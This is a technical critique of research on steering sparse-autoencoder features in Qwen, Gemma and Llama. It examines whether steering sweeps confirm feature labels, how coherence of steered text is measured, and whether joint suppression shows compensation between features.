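A monotonic curve still doesn't show that the label is right. The label for #22082 is about art, while the curve counts words like "consciousness" and "reality". The 98.6% at +500 means that 71 of 72 answers contained such a word, so at least 35 of the 36 procedural answers did. Steering therefore has a smooth, strong effect on philosophical vocabulary, which a reader of the label would not have expected. A sweep can confirm a label only if researchers measure the behaviour the label names.

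### One vector with four effects

The features above came from SAE training, whereas Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately tried to build a vector that would have different effects at different strengths. The linear representation hypothesis is the theory behind SAEs, and it holds that concepts are directions. Hewitt tests the part that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has called "intensity as scaling", the idea that a longer vector in the same direction represents the same concept more strongly.

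Hewitt learned one vector, v, together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards one task and none of the others, and each of the other strengths does the same for a different task. Hewitt trained the vector by gradient descent, which adjusts it in many small steps, to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty that limits how far the model's output probabilities shift.

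One of the four tasks is to make responses negative in tone, as judged by a language model. A typical prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt used positive tone in earlier work but switched to negative because ordinary responses are already slightly positive. The Gemma feature has the same problem more severely, because its behaviour is already common, which leaves little room to see an effect.

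This vector shows that "intensity as scaling" does not hold for every direction. If it did, increasing the vector's strength would produce more of the same behaviour until the text broke down. A successful test of a feature label at one strength is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to another. Hewitt also reports a related failure when adding two vectors.

Hewitt interprets the experiments as evidence that the model's internal processing is highly nonlinear, but competition between outputs could explain some of the effect. If the illustration above included a fourth output with a logit of 3c − 12, the most likely output would be the plain reply at c = −2, the disclaimer at c = 2, the contemplative reply at c = 6 and the new output at c = 10, each with a probability of at least 0.79. Steering along one direction would therefore produce four behaviours at four strengths, even though it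 changes each logit at a constant rate.

I would be wrong to lean on the illustration too heavily.

The outputs in that example are mutually exclusive and start with fixed logits, whereas Hewitt's vector has to work across many prompts and whole responses, where the starting logits vary. Constant effects on the logits are unlikely to work in all these cases, so nonlinear processing in the later layers probably produces much of the vector's effect.

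### Whether learned vectors count as evidence about features

One objection is that Hewitt's vector is artificial. Hewitt trained it to produce exactly this behaviour, using gradient descent, which can set thousands of numbers freely. Nothing in SAE training encourages a feature to have four effects, so the model may never use a direction like this when it processes ordinary text.

Hewitt sees no good reason to accept the objection that learned vectors are less natural than SAE directions or differences between average states, arguing that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and that learned vectors steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may avoid these counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial to provide one and show that it does.

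Better steering is weak evidence of naturalness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that for any successful steering vector, there is a large class of others whose effects on behaviour are indistinguishable. If so, successful steering cannot show that a vector is the one the model itself uses. The same argument applies to SAE features, so a successful steering run is weaker evidence for a feature's label than is usually assumed.

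Some evidence also suggests that steering vectors and SAE features are different kinds of object. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used an SAE to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If the vectors represented the concepts in the same way as the SAE, the matching feature should have been prominent. It was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. It is therefore risky to assume that SAE features behave like Hewitt's vector. The result doesn't show that the SAE features are the natural ones, because inaccurate feature labels would also make matches rare.

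Hewitt's experiment is best taken as proof that such directions exist. It does not estimate how many SAE features behave this way, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear. The sweeps by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen are less dramatic but bear more directly on feature labels.

### The steering sweet spot

Researchers already knew that steering works only within limits. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied a steering factor from −20 to 20, a range they describe as arbitrary, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed reasonably high between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. A test of medical questions gave similar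 results.

Within the sweet spot, many effects matched the features' labels. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But over the same range, a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Staying within the sweet spot protects the model's general abilities but does not guarantee that a feature's label predicts the effect of steering it.

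Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, where they used SAE features to improve mathematical reasoning. In DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, accuracy on two problem sets rose with steering strength up to a point and then declined. They read the answers at high strengths and found many of them meaningless. At its best, steering raised accuracy from 82.67% to 85.67% on one set and from 78.6% to 83.4% on the other. The smaller gain is nine problems out of 300, and they searched for good features and strengths on those same 300 problems, so it may be partly luck.

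The accuracy curve has much the same shape as the disclaimer curve. Accuracy fell because the model's output stopped making sense, whereas Llama's disclaimers became rarer in text that was still readable. A researcher who sees only the rates cannot tell these cases apart.

### Whether the strengths are too extreme to matter

The most serious objection to the sweeps is that ordinary use would never produce such strong pushes. If a feature's activation never comes close to the equivalent of +500, the contemplative voice may show only how Qwen responds to an abnormal state. Anthropic raised the same concern about its own method, saying it could produce internal states that are "extreme or 'ungrammatical'" for the model.

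Checking this for Qwen requires comparing the lengths of the added vectors. A strength of 500 adds a vector of length 500, while an ordinary activation adds one whose length is the activation times the length of the decoder direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not report the lengths of their decoder directions, so any comparison with their activations has to assume those lengths.

The philosophy feature's activation averages 11.87 higher on introspective answers with philosophical nouns than on procedural answers. The largest such difference for any feature is 31.55. If the decoder directions have length one, as is common, a steering strength of 500 is about 42 times the first difference and 16 times the second. But these averages include tokens on which the feature is inactive, so its activation on the tokens where it is active could be several times higher.

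A rough calculation from the length of the whole state gives a smaller gap. The SAE reconstructs a state of length about 840 from 50 active features per token and a constant. If the constant contributed nothing and the 50 contributions were equal and at right angles to each other, each would have a length of about 119, and a strength of 500 would be about four times that. The constant probably contributes a good deal, which would make the typical contribution smaller and the gap wider. On either estimate, +500 is well above what an average active feature adds.

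The push looks milder when compared with the whole residual stream, though the usual figure understates it. A strength of 500 is 32% of 1,577, the average length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use to set their scale. That average covers every prompt token, including the formatting at the start, and *Qwen-Scope* reports that Qwen3-1.7B often has extremely large activations on the first token. A few such tokens could pull the average far above the typical value. The measured effects of steering on the prompts fit a typical length of about 830, close to the 840 found in the answers. A strength of 500 is about 60% of that length, and a strength of 1000 exceeds it.

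The objection is largely right about ordinary text. The disclaimer sweep is weak evidence about what the feature does when Qwen answers a question without steering, and the feature's label could still be accurate there. The objection does much less to defend the standard check, because researchers also use extreme strengths to confirm labels, as Templeton and colleagues did. Dismissing the contemplative voice because the steering was extreme would also call for caution about Golden Gate Claude.

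Gemma's we-voice is harder to dismiss as an effect of oversized steering, because it appeared in 86.1% of answers at −100, a push of only 13% of the average length of Gemma's residual stream. But even a small negative strength can put the model in a state that the feature itself would never produce. A sweep over positive strengths, up to the highest activation recorded in ordinary text and scaled by the length of the decoder direction, would avoid both oversized pushes and negative strengths. It would also test strengths between 0 and +500, where the disclaimer feature might still behave as its label says.

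## Telling a new behaviour from broken text

When a behaviour becomes rarer under strong steering, the model may have switched to a different way of writing, or its text may have become incoherent. Only the first counts as a mode switch, so the evidence for a mode switch depends on how Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measure coherence.

The rates can be misleading, as they are for Qwen feature #2932, labelled "metaphysical questions". The share of answers with a philosophical noun was 2.8% at −1000, 18.1% at −500, 48.6% at 0, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. Simple automatic rules flagged 88.9% of the answers at +1000 as broken, so the final drop shows only that the model could no longer write, although on a graph it looks as if the response has reversed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen include this feature as an example of a false switch.

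*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety classifiers may count an output as successfully steered even when it is broken text, such as repeated phrases, stray punctuation or formatting with no content.

### Four measures of coherence

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measure the coherence of steered text in four ways. Their loop-and-length rules flag an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row.

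The diversity ratio compares the variety of words in steered and unsteered answers. An answer's variety is its number of different words divided by its total number of words. The ratio is the average variety of all answers at one steering strength, divided by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 1 means that steering has not reduced the average variety.

They count an answer as intact if no sequence of five words occurs twice and at least 60% of its words are different.

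For the likelihood test, they give the steered answer to the unsteered model and calculate its average surprise per token:

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. A low value means the text is predictable under the unsteered model. A coherence test based on this value rejects text that scores far above ordinary answers.

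The invented examples below show what each measure can miss. Each stands for a whole answer that continues in the same way. The likelihood results are expectations, since actual scores depend on the model.

| Text | Loop-and-length rules | Different words | Intact | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup soup soup soup soup soup soup | Flagged | 1 of 7 | No | Accepted |
| soup, soup, soup, soup, soup, soup, soup | Not flagged | 1 of 7 | No | Accepted |
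| I reflect on the meaning of life, and I reflect on the meaning of time, and I reflect on the meaning of love | Not flagged | 10 of 23 | No | Accepted |
| Simmer the quiet invoice until its ladder forgives the moon | Not flagged | 9 of 10 | Yes | Rejected |
| To make soup is to ask what warmth means | Not flagged | 8 of 9 | Yes | Rejected |

The loop rule misses repeated words separated by commas because it allows only spaces between them. The invoice sentence is nonsense, but its words are varied, so only the likelihood test rejects it. The last sentence is readable, and the likelihood test rejects it only because it would be odd in a recipe.

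The two measures of variety have weaknesses. Long texts reuse common words more than short ones do, so a steered answer can seem more varied just because it is shorter. The limit of 256 tokens per answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The standard for an intact answer is also too strict for recipes and instructions, which repeat phrases even when nothing is wrong. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the philosophy feature at +500, the procedural answers had a diversity ratio of 0.92, but only 15.6% counted as intact. The diversity ratio is therefore the better measure for comparing different kinds of prompt.

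They describe loop-and-length detectors as standard in steering research, but some studies already use stricter checks. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) measures how often sequences of two, three and four words recur, and rejects any output without a verb. A check like this should catch the sentence about reflecting on the meaning of life.

### The diversity audit

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied the measures of variety to every steering condition from which they had drawn a conclusion. These are the results for the main single-feature sweeps.

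| Feature and prompts | Strength | Flagged by the rules | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen disclaimer feature, questions about what it is | −1000 | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| | −500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| | +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| | +1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Gemma #3997, introspective | −400 | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |
| | −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| | +200 | 0% | 0.89 | 44.4% |
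| | +400 | 13.9% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama #38565, all six prompts | −10 | 0% | 0.86 | 13.3% |
| Llama #38565, introspective | +10 | 0% | 1.08 | 100% |
| Llama #38565, procedural | +10 | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

With the disclaimer feature at +500, the rules flagged none of the 96 answers as broken. But only 12 were intact, and the answers had less than half the usual variety of words. The questions can't be the cause, because 86 of the 96 answers to the same questions were intact at −500.

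The audit undermines the disclaimer curve. Disclaimers became rarer at +500 and disappeared at +1000, but most of the text was damaged at +500 and all of it was damaged at +1000. The drop to zero resembles the collapse of feature #2932, although the rules flagged 88.9% of answers in one case and 2.1% in the other, probably because the text broke in different ways. Excluding the strengths at which most answers were damaged leaves only −500 and 0, between which the disclaimer rate rises from 72.9% to 87.5%, as the label predicts.

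The 12 intact answers at +500 might still contain a real switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the contemplative voice as fully coherent in a minority of samples. But 33 of the 96 answers at that strength contained a disclaimer, and the published totals don't rule out that all 12 intact answers were among them. Anyone could check this in the released text. Even if all 12 were contemplative and free of disclaimers, they would be a small sample to support the study's main example on Qwen.

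At +500 the model used about 15 introspective expressions per 100 words, which is more than any ordinary style would explain. Low variety alone could be a matter of style, since contemplative writing often repeats the same words and many prayers would fail the test for intact text.

The philosophy feature has a similar problem. Its effect on procedural answers became clear only at +1000, where those answers had a diversity ratio of 0.39 and only 4.4% were intact. Any steering of this size reduces variety somewhat. Steering in random directions at −1000 lowered the ratio to 0.65, the same as steering with the philosophy feature at −1000.

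Llama shows the same threshold more cleanly. When feature #38565 was amplified by up to 5, the nouns typical of Llama's introspective answers never appeared in its procedural ones. At +10, they appeared in 80% of recipes, 60% of engine explanations and 50% of tyre instructions. There were only ten answers per prompt, but most of the text was intact. A researcher who tested only at +5 would have missed this effect, even though the response never changes direction as steering gets stronger.

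### Why the likelihood test runs backwards

The likelihood test favours some broken text because language models assign high probability to repeated text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words became more probable, and their probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. This happened even when the "sentences" were random strings of words. Text from a model stuck in a loop therefore scores better on the likelihood test the longer the loop continues.

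A change of style lowers the probability that the unsteered model assigns to a text, even when the text is well written. For example, the model assigns a low probability to a thoughtful remark about the meaning of warmth in a recipe, because recipes rarely contain such remarks.

In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results, a likelihood test would accept broken text and reject a contemplative voice. With Qwen feature #21165 at +500, the model wrote strings of words separated by commas, such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", but the average surprise was only 1.3 times that of unsteered answers. The disclaimer feature at +500 produced the contemplative voice, and the ratio was 6.8. If unsteered answers had about the same score in both sweeps, the typical token probability was roughly 0.72 for unsteered answers, 0.66 for the comma-separated words and 0.11 for the contemplative voice.

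Other studies have found similar problems with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language. At one steering strength, a tenth of the answers collapsed into loops of words like "singular" and "singularly", yet perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text. The ratio was 1.13 when a separate Llama model scored the answers, so the result doesn't depend on a model scoring its own output. Perplexity did detect other failures, as some of the strongest steering raised it more than tenfold.

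Perplexity can also fall as text gets worse. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared weak and strong steering towards emotions. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, perplexity under strong steering was 0.3 times its value under weak steering, and Jeong classed the output as repetitive. In the base Gemma-2 2B, the ratio was 0.2, but Jeong classed the output as coherent. Any cut-off that flagged the repetitive output for its low ratio would also have flagged the coherent output.

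Researchers still use likelihood in this way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the likelihood of steered text under the unsteered model to indicate how natural the text is. It measures only the first 50 tokens, so it would also miss loops that begin later. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that perplexity did not fully track the loss of coherence that GPT-4.1-mini judged in steered text from Qwen2.5-7B. A test of instruction-following missed the early stages of breakdown altogether.

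Some uses of likelihood avoid this problem. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, recommended taking likelihood into account when evaluating steering. They had GPT-4 write pairs of continuations in advance, one showing the desired behaviour and one opposing it, and measured how steering changed the probability of each. Because the steered model doesn't write the text being scored, it can't get a good score by repeating itself.

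Only one part of the claim that the likelihood test gets its results backwards is well supported. Feature #21165 and Pletenev's results clearly show that the test can accept broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also argue that it rejects coherent changes of style, but both of their examples are doubtful. With the disclaimer feature at +500, seven in eight answers were not intact. Feature #9562 had a surprise of 7.3 times the baseline, and they later rejected it as degenerate. The likelihood test may have been right to reject both. The disclaimer feature also shows that repetitive text isn't always predictable, perhaps because the model keeps rearranging the same unusual phrases without settling into an exact loop. Scoring Gemma's we-voice at −200 would be a better test, because that text is clearly readable.

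### The screen of 50 features

To look for more mode switches, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered each of the 50 top-ranked features on Qwen at five strengths on the six main prompts. They collected eight answers per prompt at each strength, or 12,000 in total. For each feature, they tracked nouns that appeared in at least three of the five ordinary answers on which it was most active. A feature counted as a candidate mode switch if these nouns became rarer where its label would not predict it and the text still passed the loop-and-length rules and the likelihood test. They fixed this procedure in their released code before generating any of the answers.

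The screen classed 11 features as breaking down and 38 as monotonic or flat. It flagged only one candidate, #21165, whose typical nouns fell from 45.8% of answers to 2.1% or less. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read the answers and found the comma-separated junk described above. Distinct words made up 9% of the text, compared with 62% without steering. They then added minimum levels for word variety and for the share of letters in the text. With these minimums, the screen flagged none of the 50 features.

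They also ran a more general search on the same answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the nouns in the steered and unsteered answers for each feature and strength. The divergence is 0 when two sets of answers use the same nouns equally often and 1 when they have no nouns in common. Of the 79 conditions that passed the revised coherence check, the disclaimer feature at +500 had the second-highest score (0.658), behind #9562 (0.736).

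The ten highest-scoring conditions then went through a blind review. For each one, a labeller described the steered and unsteered answers without knowing which were which. Two verifiers then examined the case, one for coherence and the other for whether the label made sense. In all ten cases, both verifiers judged the text degenerate.

The study's own review therefore rejected its main example on Qwen. The verifiers had instructions to reject by default, so their unanimous rejection is weaker evidence than it seems. But the labellers had no such instruction, and they described the steered text as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten pairs and the unsteered text as coherent in all ten. The revised coherence check had accepted all of these conditions.

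The review also casts doubt on some features that seemed well behaved. Feature #22082, the study's example of a monotonic response, was among the ten rejected cases. The 38 features classed as monotonic or flat are less reassuring because the checks used to classify them can miss repeated phrases.

The screen found no mode switches in 50 features, but this doesn't show that they are rare, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rightly decline to estimate how common they are. On Qwen, amplification strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text, so the screen was unlikely to find a coherent switch. It also didn't test any strengths between 0 and +500, where a switch might occur before the damage begins.

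The rule would also have missed the kind of switch the researchers claimed for the disclaimer feature. It requires a feature's typical nouns to become rarer, but the disclaimer feature's nouns became more common, appearing in 97.9% of answers at a steering strength of +500. Both searches looked only at nouns, so they could easily miss a change of pronouns like Gemma's we-voice. The researchers haven't run the 50-feature screen on Gemma or Llama, where steered text stays readable over a more useful range of strengths.

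### What remains of the evidence

The Gemma feature doesn't meet the study's definition of a mode switch, because amplifying it reduces disclaimers only at +400, where the diversity ratio is 0.51 and no answer is intact.

At −200, 22 of the 36 answers combine a readable we-voice with a disclaimer. The we-voice shows that the label is incomplete, which is a weaker claim than that the feature's effect changes direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen count a coherent new voice as meeting their criterion, although their definition also requires a non-monotonic response.

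The first version of the study, titled *Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders*, made stronger claims. It reported a "coherent contemplative-philosopher voice" on Qwen at +500, and assessed coherence using automatic flags, likelihood and the length of the residual stream. The revision adds the diversity audit and describes the switch as "clean on Gemma and only partly clean on Qwen". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen deserve credit for publishing an audit that weakened their own main example. But the revision still calls the disclaimer feature an established switch, which is hard to reconcile with the blind review's verdict.

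The Gemma figures also changed when the revision used a wider set of patterns to detect disclaimers. The first version counted only phrases like "As a large language model", and its disclaimer rate fell from 94.4% at +100 to 80.6% at +200, with no answers flagged as broken. This looked like the start of a reversal in readable text. The revision found disclaimers in 97.2% of answers at both strengths, so some answers had apparently dropped the stock phrase but kept the disclaimer.

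The Llama result is the best remaining evidence for a coherent, non-monotonic response. By +10, disclaimers had fallen from 23 of 60 answers to 8, while all the introspective answers and most of the procedural ones were intact. The fall is probably too large to be chance, although the answers come from only six prompts. Because the result covers one feature on one model, it shows that such responses can occur but not how common they are.

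The steered text also fits the feature's label, "encyclopedic AI-capabilities". At +10, Llama outputs "I can process vast amounts of information" when asked what fascinates it.

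## Steering several features at once

Suppressing a feature may change nothing because another part of the model has the same effect. Researchers call this compensation. Suppose a model writes a disclaimer whenever at least one of three features is active. Removing any one feature changes nothing, so three separate tests would each suggest that the feature tested has no role. Removing all three stops the disclaimers.

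If one active feature is enough to produce a disclaimer, amplifying one of the three should produce it, and amplifying the other two as well should add little. When features compensate for one another, suppressing only one should therefore have little effect, while amplifying only one should have a large effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The clearest measurements of compensation come from attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one token to another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified three main heads that write the correct name and eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues measured the model's margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

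Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

A joint effect larger than the sum doesn't prove compensation, because damage might grow faster than the size of the intervention. Gong and colleagues found better evidence. The backup heads' contribution grew as more of the main heads were removed, while that of randomly chosen heads stayed flat. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Normalisation could have enlarged the backups' contribution automatically, but about 80% of the growth remained when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

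To find backups without knowing them beforehand, they scored each head u by how much its importance grows once a set of main heads S has gone:

score(u) = effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u alone

The score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement of single components in the intact model. The same logic applies to SAE features. If suppressing one feature has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant or a backup, and repeating the test with more prompts of the same kind won't show which.

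It is less clear that SAE features compensate for one another as these heads do. The features of one SAE all describe the state at a single layer, and steering there affects only later layers. If a researcher suppresses one feature at layer 20, the other layer-20 features can become more active in response only if the model then writes different text. Any immediate compensation has to happen in later layers, which might draw the same information from the remaining features.

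### Three Qwen features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested joint steering on Qwen by adding the decoder directions of the philosophy, disclaimer and wonder features, each scaled to length one:

h′ = h + c·(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ + ŵ₃)

They collected 12 answers to each of the six main prompts at each strength. The table counts answers containing "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy".

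| Joint steering strength | −1500 | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective answers with one of the nouns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Procedural answers with one of the nouns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| All answers flagged as broken text | 51.4% | 30.6% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At −500, few answers triggered the loop-and-length rules, but many were useless. One soup recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". A set of tyre instructions repeated "Clamp Clamp (CCL)", and an engine explanation "high-pressure, and high-pressure". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as placeholder text, in which an answer keeps its layout but invented codes replace the content. Suppressing a single feature at −500 left the procedural answers intact.

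They attribute the difference to compensation, arguing that each of the three directions carries content, so the model can draw on the other two when one is missing. Suppressing all three removes the content but leaves the layout. They conclude that the features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for what they call grounded composition, meaning answers with real substance.

This explanation does not fit the recipes well. The three features ranked highly because they were much more active on introspective answers than on procedural ones, so there is little reason to think that a soup recipe depends on them. A strength of −500 subtracts their directions even where the features are inactive, so the subtraction itself may break the recipe, whether or not the recipe depends on those features.

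A more direct test of compensation would be to set the features' activations to zero, first one at a time and then together, on the introspective prompts where they are active. If philosophical vocabulary remained when each feature was zeroed alone but disappeared when all were zeroed together, the features would be compensating for one another, as the heads in GPT-2 do.

### Counting placeholder text

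To measure the effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wrote a detector for placeholder text. It flags an answer that contains at least two upper-case codes in brackets, such as "(CCL)" or "(BCCB)", or any quantity of the form "Vc. 100+". At −500 it flagged 7 of the 72 answers: 4 of the 12 recipes, 2 of the 12 tyre instructions, 1 of the 36 introspective answers and none of the 12 engine explanations.

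Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen almost certainly wrote the detector after generating the answers. Its patterns match strings that the study quotes from the joint condition, and "Vc." would have been hard to think of in advance. They say they fixed some other parts of the design before generating text, including the choice of comparison features described below, but they don't say this about the detector.

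A detector built from the failures of one condition will tend to find more failures in that condition than in others. It can show that another condition doesn't produce this kind of text, but that condition may do just as much damage in a form the detector misses. A fairer test would have a reader identify the type of failure in answers from every condition, without knowing which condition produced each answer.

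The detector may also miss many of the answers it should flag. It flags 4 of the 12 recipes, whereas the first version of the study reported the placeholder pattern in 10. However, a hand check found invented names, codes or placeholder quantities in all seven flagged answers, so none was an ordinary answer that happened to contain an abbreviation.

Next, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether any three features would have the same effect. They found 71 features that were active on procedural answers but did little to distinguish introspective answers from the rest. From these they drew five separate triples, each chosen so that the sum of its directions was nearly as long as the sum of the original three. They suppressed each triple at −500 on the same prompts.

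| Features suppressed | Length of summed directions | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken text | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, disclaimer, wonder | 1.912 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| #173, #2898, #4306 | 1.922 | 0 of 72 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| #2168, #4317, #9334 | 1.896 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| #2275, #5354, #32569 | 1.885 | 0 of 72 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| #4138, #16375, #19547 | 1.928 | 0 of 72 | 54.2% | 1.17 |
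| #4398, #6177, #8095 | 1.896 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.39 |

The detector found no placeholder text in the 360 answers, but the loop-and-length rules flagged 82 of them (22.8%). Every unrelated triple had a higher rate of flagged answers than the original triple, and two of the five unrelated triples also had a lower diversity ratio. The triple with the highest rate of broken text had an oddly high diversity ratio, perhaps because many of its answers were very short.

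Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen take the result as a sign that damage and placeholder text are separable, which seems right. But the result weakens the larger claim about grounded composition. If that claim means that these three features are unusually important for writing a usable recipe, then suppressing them should do unusually severe damage. By the general rules, suppressing them did the least damage of any triple tested. Only the style of the failure remains specific to these features, and it was measured by a detector modelled on that style.

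The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original triple either. The unrelated features were active on procedural text, so suppressing them probably removed something the recipes needed. Triples that were as inactive on recipes as the philosophy feature would have been a closer match.

### Joint action or a bigger push

Adding directions together also makes a longer vector, so joint steering disturbs the residual stream more than single steering at the same strength. For three directions of length one, the length of the sum depends on the cosines between them:

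‖ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ + ŵ₃‖² = 3 + 2·(cos₁₂ + cos₁₃ + cos₂₃)

The cosine is −0.018 between the philosophy and disclaimer features, 0.236 between philosophy and wonder, and 0.110 between disclaimer and wonder. These cosines add up to 0.328, so the sum of the three unit vectors has length √(3 + 2·0.328), or about 1.91. Steering all three at −500 therefore gives a push of about 956, almost twice the push from steering one feature at −500.

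This affects the comparison with steering single features, which left the procedural answers intact. It also affects a smaller experiment in which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed each of the three possible pairs at −500. The same formula gives pushes of about 701, 745 and 786 for these pairs.

| Features suppressed | Strength | Size of push | Effect on procedural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
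| Any one | −500 | 500 | Intact |
| Any two | −500 | 701 to 786 | Engine explanations break, most others stay readable |
| All three | −500 | 956 | All break |
| Any one | −1000 | 1000 | Engine explanations break |

The first three rows could reflect compensation, with damage increasing as fewer features remain to take over, or just the growing size of the push. The engine prompt favours the second reading, because it breaks under any single feature once the push is large enough. The recipes and tyre instructions are harder to explain by size alone. They broke when all three features received a joint push of 956, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that pushes of 1000 on a single feature caused breakage only on the engine prompt.

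A researcher can reasonably compare joint and single steering by holding constant either the strength of each feature or the total size of the push, but with these features cannot do both at once. Holding strength constant shows what happens when two more features are added to the first. Holding total size constant shows whether the direction of the push matters apart from its size, but each feature in the joint condition then gets only about half the strength that the single feature gets. The first comparison is closer to the question of compensation, and the second is a necessary control for it.

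To check that two pushes have the same size in practice, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared two numbers: the cosine between the steered and unsteered states, and the norm ratio, which is the length of the steered state divided by that of the unsteered one. For a push of size P at right angles to a state of length H,

norm ratio = √(1 + (P/H)²)

and the cosine is 1 divided by the norm ratio. With a typical length of 830, a push of 1000 should give a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64, which is what they measured for the philosophy feature at −1000.

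The norm ratio and the cosine measure how far the state has moved. Two pushes can match on both and still point in completely different directions. This makes the two measures useful as a control, since any remaining difference between matched conditions has to come from direction.

### Size-matched controls on Qwen

For the random comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen in 50 random directions at −1000 and generated eight answers to each of the six prompts per direction. The detector found placeholder text in 6 of the 2,400 answers (0.25%), compared with 9.7% under joint suppression. On the recipe prompt alone, it found placeholder text in 2 of 400 answers, compared with 4 of 12 under joint suppression.

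The real gap is probably wider, because a hand check of the six flagged answers found only one borderline case, a soup that included "Spice Powder (PAPIZ)". The other five were three ordinary abbreviations, such as "fiscal year (FY)", and two loops. No single random direction produced more than two flags in its 48 answers. Regardless of where the detector came from, random pushes of this size very rarely make Qwen write invented codes.

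On the more general measures, the gap disappears.

| Suppression on Qwen, all six prompts | Norm ratio | Cosine | Flagged as broken text | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature at −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 4.4% | 0.65 | 1.1% |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 8.5% | 0.65 | 13.2% |
| All three features at −500 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 4.2% | 0.56 | 11.1% |

Joint suppression has the lowest diversity ratio but also the lowest rate of flagged text, and pushing the philosophy feature alone by a similar amount leaves far fewer answers intact than joint suppression does. Nobody could identify joint suppression from these numbers as the condition that destroys the model's ability to write.

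The answers do differ in kind. With the philosophy feature at −1000, Qwen's introspective answers were full of management talk, such as how to "balance increased automation with strategic patience". Steering along random directions often produced ordinary substitutes, including questions about the origin of the universe and the philosophy of mathematics. With the first five random directions, 31 of 40 recipes still mentioned tomato or olive oil and kept a recipe's structure, which suggests that the general measures underrate some usable answers.

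Loss of coherence depends on both the pattern of directions and the size of the push, although the first version of the study concluded that size does not matter. The effect of the pattern is well supported, most clearly by the unrelated triples, where pushes of nearly equal size broke anywhere from 8.3% to 54.2% of answers. The effect of size appears in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's own sweep, where broken text rose from 4.2% at −500 to 51.4% at −1500 in a fixed direction.

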